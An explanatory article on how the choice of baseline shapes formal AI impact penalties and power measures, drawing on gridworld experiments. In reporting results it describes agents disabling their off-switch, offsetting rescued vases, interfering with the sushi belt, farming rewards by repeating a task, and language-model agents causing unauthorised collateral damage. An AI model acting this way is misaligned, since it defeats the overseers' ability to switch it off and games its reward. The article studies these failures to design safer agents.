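# How the choice of baseline shapes formal measures of AI influence and power

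## What is a baseline, and why does every measure of influence need one?

A measure of influence is a formula for how much an agent changes the world, or how much it could. An agent is anything that selects actions, such as a robot, a program or a person. AI safety researchers want such measures for purposes such as penalising a machine for its side effects, working out when a machine would gain by accumulating power, and tracking how much control people keep once machines act on their behalf. The formulas come from different traditions and look quite different, but each compares the agent's behaviour or situation with a reference, called the baseline, which the person writing the formula has to choose.

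*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a small simulated world in which a robot lifts a vase off a conveyor belt before it can fall off the end and break. How much the robot changed depends on the comparison. It changed hardly anything compared with a minute earlier, when the vase was also intact, but a good deal compared with leaving the vase alone, which would have left it in pieces on the floor.

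Both answers are correct. Suppose a formula gives 1 if the vase's condition (intact or broken) differs from the baseline and 0 if it matches. If the baseline is the vase's condition a minute ago, rescuing it scores 0 and letting it break scores 1. If the baseline is its condition had the robot done nothing, the scores are reversed. Training the robot to keep the score low would therefore push it to rescue the vase under the first baseline and let it break under the second, even though the formula doesn't include the vase's value.

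Simply counting changes can't isolate the robot's influence, because the belt moves whether or not the robot does anything. A count of everything that changed in the last minute mixes changes caused by the robot with those caused by the belt, and separating them requires some idea of how the minute would have gone without the robot. Even the count itself uses a baseline, since it compares the present with the state of things a minute earlier.

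Krakovna and colleagues split the problem in two. One choice is the baseline; the other is the deviation measure, the formula that says how far the actual state lies from it (the 0-or-1 rule above is a crude one). The agent then receives its task reward minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ the actual state, $s'$ the baseline state, $d$ the deviation measure, and $\beta$ the weight given to deviation relative to the task reward. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds a third ingredient, a model that predicts what an action will do. Without one, a robot cannot foresee that the vase will fall and break, so it cannot compare that outcome with the baseline.

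### States, actions and rewards

Most of the measures use the same simplified model of an agent and its world, the Markov decision process (MDP). A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, such as the robot being in the corner and the vase two squares from the end of the belt. An action is something the agent can do, such as stepping left or lifting the vase. After each action the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

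A reward function assigns a number to what happens, such as 1 for lifting the vase and 0 for everything else. In this literature, it represents the agent's goal. A discount factor, written $\gamma$ and usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The MDP consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor.

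A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "walk to the belt, lift the vase, then stay put". The optimal value of a state is the largest discounted total reward that any policy could collect from there, on average. In the vase example, this is 0.81 if the robot needs two moves before it can lift the vase, and 0 once the vase is broken. Optimal value appears in definitions of power because it measures what the agent could achieve, whatever it actually does.

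Krakovna and colleagues also assume a null action, often called a noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Several baselines consist almost entirely of this action.

### What "had the robot done nothing" can mean

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if things had gone differently. For example, if the robot had stayed still, the vase would have broken. Such claims are easy to confuse with ordinary conditional probabilities. Conditioning on an event means asking what else is likely given that it happened, whereas intervening means forcing the event, overriding whatever normally causes it.

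The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas and to give her migraines, but the bananas themselves are harmless. With the entry's numbers, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that Cheryl ate a banana and about 0.12 given that she did not. If she treats eating the banana as an intervention, the probability is 0.26 whether or not she eats it, because the act no longer carries any information about her potassium.

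The phrase "the robot does nothing" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the power fails on one day in ten, stopping both the robot and the belt, and the staff switch the robot off on one in ten of the remaining days. Out of 100 days, the robot is idle on 19, and the belt is also stopped on 10 of those. Given that the robot is idle, the vase therefore survives with probability 10/19, or about 0.53. If we instead force the robot off on a day picked at random, the vase survives only if the power happens to be out, which has probability 0.1. Someone who has just watched the robot lift the vase knows that the power was on, so for them the probability that the vase would have survived without the robot is 0.

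The same English phrase can therefore describe three baselines. The last two differ in the order of the steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to evaluate a counterfactual, one first updates on what actually happened and only then overrides the agent's action. Naiff and Goel distinguish the two by time, using counterfactual reasoning for past events and causal reasoning for future ones.

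Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define their baseline by conditioning on nobody ever having succeeded in turning the AI on. In their set-up, the AI starts only if it receives a signal that is almost certain to get through. An interrupted signal, unlike a power cut, need not mean that much else in the world is different, so conditioning on the AI having stayed off should give nearly the same baseline as intervening to keep it off. They concede in a footnote that some counterfactual supposition may work better for anyone who mainly cares about what the AI causes.

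### Surprise in bits

Empowerment and optimisation power, two of the measures introduced below, come in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise: 1 bit for heads on a fair coin, 3 bits for an event with probability 1/8. Entropy is the average surprise over everything that might happen,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the drop in entropy about one thing that comes from learning another. If a lamp always matches its switch, and the switch is equally likely to be up or down, then a look at the switch removes the whole 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp.

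### Four kinds of reference

The robot now holds the intact vase and can put it on a shelf or a table, or drop it.

Impact measures compare what actually happened with another state or course of events, called a comparison world. For example, the comparison world could contain a vase as it was a minute ago, or as it would be now if the agent had left it alone. The score also depends on what the agent actually did.

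Theorems about power-seeking use a goal distribution, a set of probabilities over the reward functions an agent might have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Its measure, POWER, is a normalised average of a state's optimal value over such a distribution. A rough version for the vase, without discounting, gives equal weight to three goals: vase on the shelf, vase on the table, and vase in pieces. A robot holding the intact vase can achieve any of them, so it averages 1. A robot standing over the fragments can achieve only the last, so it averages 1/3. If all the weight goes on the vase being in pieces, both robots average 1, so the measured difference in power disappears even though only the goal distribution has changed.

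Empowerment drops goals altogether. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later senses, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write as

$$\max_{p(a)} I(S; A) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \big]$$

with $A$ the action and $S$ the later sensor reading. The baseline sits in the first term inside the brackets. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who does not know which action the agent took, and to compute it one needs a set of possible actions and a distribution over them. The formula takes whichever distribution gives the highest result. For the robot with three options, that means a third each, and the empowerment is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If the modeller leaves dropping the vase off the list of actions, it falls to 1 bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the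 two ends of the scale: zero bits if actions do nothing, and $\log_2 N$ bits for perfect control over $N$ distinguishable states.

Optimisation power scores an achieved outcome against a default distribution, the probabilities that outcomes would have if no optimisation took place. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of outcomes and calculates how improbable it would be, by default, to do at least as well as the achieved outcome. Suppose the robot prefers the shelf to the table and the table to the floor, and that by default the vase ends up on the shelf with probability 1/8, on the table with probability 1/8, and in pieces on the floor otherwise. Putting the vase on the shelf then scores 3 bits, and putting it on the table scores 2, because the default probability of the table or better is 1/4. If the shelf had been twice as likely by default, putting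 the vase there would have scored only 2 bits, even though the robot moved its arm in the same way.

### Worlds and weights

These references serve different purposes. A comparison world is a claim about what would have happened, or about what was the case earlier, and it can be false. For example, a designer with a poor model of the belt may wrongly think the vase would have been fine. The claim can also be ambiguous in ways that are easy to miss. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a world where nobody deployed the agent differs slightly from one where the agent is present and does nothing, since its presence can affect things. An idle robot parked beside the belt might block the vase's fall. Even an accurate comparison world may be a bad standard to hold an agent to, as with the broken vase.

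A goal distribution with equal weights on shelf, table and pieces doesn't predict events, so no experiment with the belt could show it to be wrong. But the weights are arbitrary, and the result depends on them. If we split "on the shelf" into "left end of the shelf" and "right end of the shelf" and keep the weights equal, the score of the robot standing over the fragments drops from 1/3 to 1/4, even though nothing has happened to the robot. Some of this arbitrariness goes away if we read the distribution as a belief about which goal the agent has, a reading Turner and colleagues allow. The distribution is then a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, but it is a forecast of the agent's aims, not of the world without the agent.

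People can settle a dispute over a comparison world, at least in principle, by switching the robot off and watching the belt, but the answer to a dispute over weights depends on what the measure is for.

Empowerment and optimisation power fall somewhere between. The list of actions in an empowerment calculation is factual, because the robot either can drop the vase or cannot. The distribution over those actions is a device for scoring the state, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) call it in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which applies the measure to people. It does not predict anything. For optimisation power, Yudkowsky allows the default distribution to come from counting the possible outcomes, which makes it a pure weighting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead reads it as beliefs about the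 outcome if the agent does not act, or takes some default action. On that reading the distribution is a comparison world spread over many outcomes, and it raises the same question of whether "does not act" means conditioning or intervening.

Any of these baselines can be tested with two questions. The first is whether a measure using that baseline classifies the rescue or the breakage as dangerous, and the robot that keeps its options open or the one that shuts itself down. The second is whether the baseline can still be defined when the agent is part of the model. In an MDP, the agent is outside the environment and affects it only by choosing one action at a time. A real robot is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it models, with no fixed boundary between the two. It draws power from the same supply as the belt, and its controller is part of the hardware in the room. "The robot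 does nothing" could then mean that the robot's motors are off, that its controller runs but sends no commands, or that there is only empty floor where the robot would be.

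## Should an agent's impact be measured from the starting state, from inaction or from its last step?

At each step, the agent receives the task reward minus an impact penalty, $\beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$, where $d$ measures how far the state $s_{t+1}$ deviates from the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$. A designer can change the baseline or the deviation measure without changing the other, which makes it easier to find the cause of bad behaviour. If an agent behaves badly with one baseline under several deviation measures, the baseline is probably the cause. Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of three baselines and several deviation measures for this reason.

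The starting-state baseline is $s_0$, the state of the world at deployment. The inaction baseline is $s_t^{(0)}$, the state at time $t$ if the agent had taken the null action from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is $s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state at time $t$ if the agent had replaced only its last action with the null action. The superscript is the number of steps on which the agent acted.

None of these baselines has to be a good state. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) want the baseline to represent what happens by default, which may be bad, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) contrasts this with work that uses "no optimisation" as a reference for how well a system performs.

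### The sushi belt

Krakovna and colleagues use gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square elsewhere, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

The starting-state baseline counts eaten sushi as a deviation, no matter who ate it. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by pushing the dish off the belt so that the person can't eat it. This is interference: the agent stops a change it did not cause, because the measure penalises that change.

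The 2020 paper gives interference an exact definition. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty (or bonus) for side effects remains. If doing nothing is then no longer the best policy, there is an incentive to interfere. The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can call "sushi on the belt" and "sushi eaten". Doing nothing leads from the first to the second, with no way back, while another action keeps the sushi where it is. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for being able to reach each state later, with weight $F_0$ on the sushi being on the belt and $F_1$ on its having been eaten. Keeping the sushi then beats doing nothing whenever

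$$F_0 > (1-\gamma) F_1$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent interferes unless the second weight is at least 100 times the first, so adjusting the weights is not a promising solution.

An impact measure can remove the agent's incentive to interfere by giving it no credit for options that would have disappeared anyway. Krakovna and colleagues do this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that starts from the inaction baseline, and rewarding the agent for a future task only once both could have completed it. They prove that this removes the incentive in deterministic worlds.

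The inaction baseline is harder to define when events are random. In the paper's example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on the others, so comparing the outcome with an average of the two cases is wrong in both. The right comparison is with what would have happened on that particular occasion, which is the counterfactual reading of "had the robot done nothing". A simulator can produce this by rerunning the world with the same random numbers, but the paper offers no clear way to do it elsewhere.

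### The vase belt

The inaction baseline doesn't count the eaten sushi as the agent's impact, because the person eats it in the comparison world too. But it creates a different problem in the conveyor belt example, where the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. In the comparison world the agent never moved and the vase is broken, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The agent can remove this deviation by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

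Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the rescue earns 50 and leaves 17 steps to go, and the deviation is 0.05 on every step while the vase is whole. At $\beta = 10$, an agent that keeps the vase safe loses $17 \times 0.5 = 8.5$ to the penalty and ends with 41.5. If it offsets the rescue by putting the vase back at once, and the vase breaks after five steps, it loses 2.5 and ends with 47.5. At $\beta = 1$ the totals are 49.15 and 49.75. Offsetting beats keeping the vase safe at every positive $\beta$, because the agent already has the reward and offsetting ends the penalty sooner. Once $\beta$ passes 200, the agent does better by never rescuing the vase.

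### One step of inaction

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so an intact vase becomes the baseline. The agent receives the penalty for the rescue once, in the same step as the reward, and gains nothing by reversing the rescue.

The drawback of measuring from the last step is that it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole whether or not the agent put it there. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on its last step. Comparing the states directly therefore never detects the damage.

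Inaction rollouts are meant to fix this. A model of the environment plays the null action forward from the actual state and from the baseline state, and the deviation measure compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted sum over all later steps, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ on the state $k$ steps ahead. In the belt example, suppose the value is 1 while the agent could still have an intact vase and 0 once it has broken. The future with the vase on the belt has values 1, 1, 0, 0, ..., and the other future has 1 throughout. The weighted difference is $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the vase instead broke after 100 steps, the weighted difference would still be about 0.37, whereas a comparison at step nine would show no difference.

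Lindner and colleagues object that these rollouts treat each action as the agent's last, so if a robot jumps, the rollout includes the jump but no controlled landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead of the null action.

### How far is the world from the baseline?

The simplest deviation measures ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

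$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Unreachability is then

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a baseline state five steps away gives a deviation of about 0.05, and an unreachable one gives 1. With no discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), only irreversible changes count.

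Unreachability can't tell a small irreversible change from a large one. Breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable, and so does breaking a hundred, so the deviation is 1 in both cases. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all $n$ states $x$ in the world:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big)$$

Attainable utility replaces the states with a chosen set of $m$ reward functions, and compares the optimal value $V_i$ of each one:

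$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

Relative reachability and attainable utility can give very different answers. In a world of 100 intact vases that the agent can break but not mend, each breakage halves the number of combinations of broken and intact vases that the agent can still reach. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is therefore 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two, and almost 1 for ten or a hundred. If attainable utility uses one goal per vase, worth 1 if that vase ends up intact, the penalties for one, two, ten and a hundred broken vases are 0.01, 0.02, 0.1 and 1. Relative reachability penalizes the first breakage heavily and the last fifty hardly at all. Measures of this kind therefore depend on how goals are weighted as well as on the comparison world, and a designer has to justify both choices.

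The formulas also differ in whether they count gains as well as losses. Relative reachability, as written, uses a truncated difference, $\max(\cdot, 0)$, which counts only losses. Attainable utility uses an absolute difference, which counts both. Either measure can use either type of difference.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli built attainable utility into a complete method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). They assume that designers will get the reward function wrong and need to correct it later. An agent that has broken the factory's equipment cannot do well under any corrected reward, so it should preserve its ability to pursue other goals, even though nobody yet knows which goal is the right one. The agent maximises

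$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward function $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ is the null action, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. The $\varnothing$ terms provide the stepwise inaction baseline.

The denominator makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every $Q_i(s,a)$ is then 0, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent nets $1 - \lambda$. At the default of $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing the task. If $\lambda$ is above 1, finishing would lose it reward, so it never finishes.

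Turner and colleagues used 30 random auxiliary reward functions by default, but five were enough to stop the agent pushing a crate into a corner. They infer that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others.

### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations with tabular Q-learning, in which an agent builds a table of the long-run reward from each action in each state. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, measured whether the agent did the task as the designers wanted. They scaled this score so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. For every penalty in every world, they tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance.

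On the sushi belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason either to disturb the dish or to avoid it. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, so adding the penalty made the agent do worse. All measures came close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. With the starting-state baseline, unreachability also avoided interference, but only by accident, because the starting state is out of reach in this world whatever the agent does. The penalty is therefore constant and has no effect on behaviour.

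The vase belt produced the opposite pattern. The unpenalised agent scored 0.98, and every measure did well with the starting-state baseline, because the vase is whole at the start. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent rescued the vase and then put it back. The undiscounted, truncated version of relative reachability avoided this because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and destroys no options, so there is no penalty to offset. Every version with an absolute difference led to offsetting, since a rescued vase creates options that the comparison world lacks. The discounted, truncated version of attainable utility gave mixed results, which the paper attributes to learning probably not having converged. Every measure passed with the stepwise inaction baseline.

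In a third world, the results differed by deviation measure. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the starting position after either route, because it ends up on the other side of the box. With all three baselines, unreachability therefore scored 0 and the other two measures scored close to 1.

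In the last world, somebody is about to switch the agent off, and the agent can disable the switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent in the comparison world is off and can achieve nothing. If a goal is worth 0 there and 10 to an agent that has disabled the switch, the truncated difference is $\max(0 - 10, 0) = 0$ and the absolute difference is 10. Consistent with this, agents penalised with the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, and agents penalised with the absolute versions did not. However, absolute differences also penalise an agent for improving things.

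The table gives the results for one measure, relative reachability with discounting and a truncated difference.

| World and unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the dish off the belt | fails | passes | passes |
| Vase: puts the vase back | passes | fails | passes |
| Box: pushes it into the corner | passes | passes | passes |
| Off-switch: disables it | passes | fails | not run |

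The entry is missing because the software could compute rollouts only for deterministic worlds. Turner and colleagues fill this gap for their own measure, AUP, by running it in five gridworlds that test for similar behaviours and changing one design choice at a time. The full method, with the stepwise inaction baseline, absolute differences and nine-step rollouts, passed all five tests. The agent disabled the off-switch in the version that counted only losses and in the version without rollouts. Without rollouts, AUP compares disabling the switch with a single null action. The agent could still disable the switch on the step after that null action, so the measured difference is small. They calculate that, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 without rollouts instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the $\gamma = 0.996$ they used.

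The two teams' results differ in one case. With the starting-state baseline, the agent with the attainable utility penalty left the switch alone in Krakovna's experiments but disabled it in Turner's. The penalty weight, $\lambda$, is a likely reason. Turner's team held it at 0.67 in this comparison and reports that the starting-state version behaves well only when $\lambda$ is above 1, whereas Krakovna's team picked the best of eight weights for each penalty.

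Choosing weights by the hidden performance score shows each penalty at the best of the eight weights tried, but nobody deploying a real system would have that score. A score of 0 is therefore strong evidence against a combination, because none of the eight weights made it work, while a score of 1 shows only that some weight works in that world. Lindner and colleagues point out that the usual procedure, which starts with a high weight and lowers it until the agent does something, can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage.

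Krakovna's team also had a perfect simulator to work out what the null action would have led to, so the experiments cannot show what happens when an agent has to guess its baseline. The worlds have quirks too, and Krakovna described one on the podcast AXRP in 2021. In the first version of the vase world, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She fixed this by making it impossible for the agent to catch up with a vase that was back on the belt. Worlds like these are good for proving that a bad incentive exists, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would matter.

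### When undoing is the right thing to do

On these results the stepwise inaction baseline looks best, and Krakovna thought so at the time. An example in the 2020 paper changed her mind. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

With the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage, and this penalty stands whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, an agent that leaves the door open has a total penalty of 1. An agent that closes it also has a total of 1 with a truncated difference, but 2 with an absolute difference, because closing the door changes the vase's future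 a second time. With the inaction baseline, the agent never opened the door and the vase is whole, so closing the door brings the world back towards the baseline.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but we want the agent to do it, because opening the door was only a means of getting to the store. We don't want the agent to undo its rescue of the vase, because saving the vase from the belt was the point of the task. The stepwise inaction baseline rules out both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline encourages both.

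The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to keep the agent from defeating the purpose of the task. In the vase world, the designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for removing it from the belt. With the deviation of 0.05 used earlier, a reward of 1 per step would outweigh the penalty for any $\beta$ below 20.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. An agent that earns a reward for every step after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state. Some tasks never reach a finished state. In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan raised the related difficulty that the value of a cure for cancer lies in what people do with the years they gain, and no designer could list all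 of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was hard.

The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer the agent operates. After a year, it describes a world in which the agent has been idle for a year, which may bear little resemblance to the present one. Naiff and Goel add that undoing old changes can do serious harm, because people will have made plans around them. They see some merit in a compromise in which the agent chooses its next several steps together and compares them with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse last year's work. This compromise would still not penalise damage that appears after the period ends.

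Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to determine which effects the agent may undo. It could undo anything except the effects of reaching its goal. This handles both the vase and the door if the task has a goal state and someone can supply the graph. Neither condition is easy to meet outside a toy world, and Krakovna said in the interview that she found all the existing baselines unsatisfying.

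### Larger worlds

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. A world with a billion states has about $10^{18}$ such pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test environment of roughly this size and said that impact measures needed more research before they could be used there. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for tasks like creating cells in marked places or clearing red ones, and the side effect to avoid is disturbing patterns of green cells.

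In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward function, the output of a neural network trained to compress the screen into one number. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty. In the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as PPO. In a version with more green cells, it caused 63% as many and also earned less reward. In the clearing task, it still caused about three quarters as many. In the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP caused 39% as many side effects as PPO and earned 111% as much reward.

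They also tried a penalty based on the starting-state baseline. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, it kept side effects low but earned less reward than AUP. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. As the sushi belt example suggests, the starting state is a tolerable baseline only when little changes by itself.

The SafeLife results are the best evidence that a stepwise penalty can work beyond toy worlds, but they don't settle which baseline is right, because the test's side-effect score itself uses an inaction baseline. It compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the game had run without the agent. It is also unclear why four or eight auxiliary reward functions worked worse than one, the reverse of what happened in the gridworlds.

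The 2020 future-tasks paper scaled up more modestly, replacing its exact calculation with a neural network. On the sushi belt, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. In a three-box puzzle too large for the exact method to fit in memory, the network cut side effects from 3 per episode to about 1. The approximation preserved the benefit of the baseline better than the protection against side effects.

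Later work has not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only negative changes, the same combination with which an agent disabled its off-switch in Turner's gridworld. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the AUP formula to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers and use a designated cautious action, such as deferring, as the baseline. Letting the designer choose that action helps where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a bend.

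*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language-model agents on office work and counts any change the user had not authorised as collateral damage, rather than comparing the result with that of an idle agent. Across 201 tasks and 11 leading models, collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This standard doesn't require simulating what would have happened otherwise, but someone has to write down what the user allowed.

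## What could replace "doing nothing" as the default?

Suppose a computer is driving a car along a winding road, and its null action is to leave the wheel and accelerator as they are. At the next bend, doing nothing means a crash. A penalty that uses that crash as its baseline doesn't count any lesser harm.

In a small example, one goal is worth 1 if the car can still drive after the bend, and another is worth 1 if it still has both wing mirrors. A crash puts both goals out of reach, while clipping a wall breaks a mirror and rules out only the second. The table gives the average difference in attainable utility between the car after the bend and the car under each of two possible defaults.

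| At the bend, the car | Default: leave the controls alone (counting losses only) | Default: leave the controls alone (counting losses and gains) | Default: follow the lane (either way of counting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets round safely | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| loses a mirror | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| crashes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the crash is the baseline, a penalty for losses is the same for all three outcomes. Penalizing gains as well makes the ranking worse, because the crash then gets the lowest penalty and a careful driver could halve its penalty by knocking off a mirror. Only the lane-following default ranks the outcomes sensibly.

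Always taking the null action is itself a policy, and its safety depends on what the agent has already set in motion. Leaving the controls alone is safe in a parked car but deadly in a moving one. The inaction baseline avoids this problem by comparing the car with one that never left the garage. The stepwise inaction baseline starts from the moving car, so it includes whatever would happen if the agent took the null action there.

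### Braking for a red light

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) uses another moving car to show why better predictions can't repair the stepwise baseline. The car has to accelerate to reach its destination, then continues at a constant speed by default. Ahead of it, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Inaction rollouts predict the collision, but as with the open front door, the agent gets the whole penalty when it accelerates. Driving on then adds no penalty, and braking may well add a new one.

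We want an agent to offset its effects by braking or closing the door, but not by putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Neither inaction baseline contains information about which effects were the point of the task, so there is a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and discouraging unwanted offsetting.

Vika would leave this to the task reward, as the future-tasks paper does. Where that isn't feasible, the post suggests a hybrid for tasks that give a reward only on success. The inaction baseline runs from the initial state and restarts from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. Taking the vase off the belt earns a reward, so the baseline restarts with the vase safe and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Accelerating earns no reward, so the baseline still has a parked car and a living pedestrian, and the agent has a reason to brake. But the designer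 can't add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, because a bonus for every hundred metres, for example, would restart the baseline with the car at full speed and make the collision the default outcome again.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 low-impact paper, objected that the example needs some understanding of what matters, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should weigh them. Hitting the pedestrian destroys more options, so it would get the larger penalty. Alex Turner, who developed AUP, conceded that this approach has limits. Counting the agent's own options won't show whether people care more about cats or pigeons, or detect a vase broken on the other side of the planet, and a better default would not fix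 either problem.

### An agent that pays to restrict itself

Armstrong had a second objection, which he set out in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own later choices. This is a weakness because its surroundings can extract reward from it for nothing. In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty is AUP with a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, which is worth $\gamma^n$ when the button is $n$ steps away. The direct route takes the robot from seven steps away from the red button to three, and then back to seven. With the stepwise baseline, most of the step-by-step differences cancel, and the total penalty is

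$$2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

At $\gamma = 0.8$, this comes to 0.60. If the blue button gives a reward of 4 and is eight steps away, it is worth $4 \times 0.8^8 = 0.67$, so the trip has a net value of 0.07.

Now suppose the robot permanently gives up moving south, which it needs to do to reach the red button but not the blue one. (In Armstrong's version, the block is temporary.) The value of the red button falls from $\gamma^7 = 0.21$ to 0, so the robot incurs a single penalty of 0.21. After that, nothing it does can change the value, so the trip nets 0.46. The robot would therefore sacrifice up to 0.39 to lose an ability it was never going to use.

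Armstrong extends the argument from the stepwise baseline to the starting-state and inaction baselines. In both comparison worlds the robot stays where it began, seven steps from the red button, so its penalty at distance $n$ is $|\gamma^n - \gamma^7|$, or 0.30 at the closest point. It can avoid this penalty by making itself unable to reach the red button in fewer than seven steps. This extension relies on absolute differences. If the measure counts only losses, the robot incurs no penalty under these two baselines for getting closer to the red button, and in this example it has no reason to restrict itself. With the stepwise baseline it still does, because walking back from three steps to seven incurs a penalty of 0.30, which is more than 0.21.

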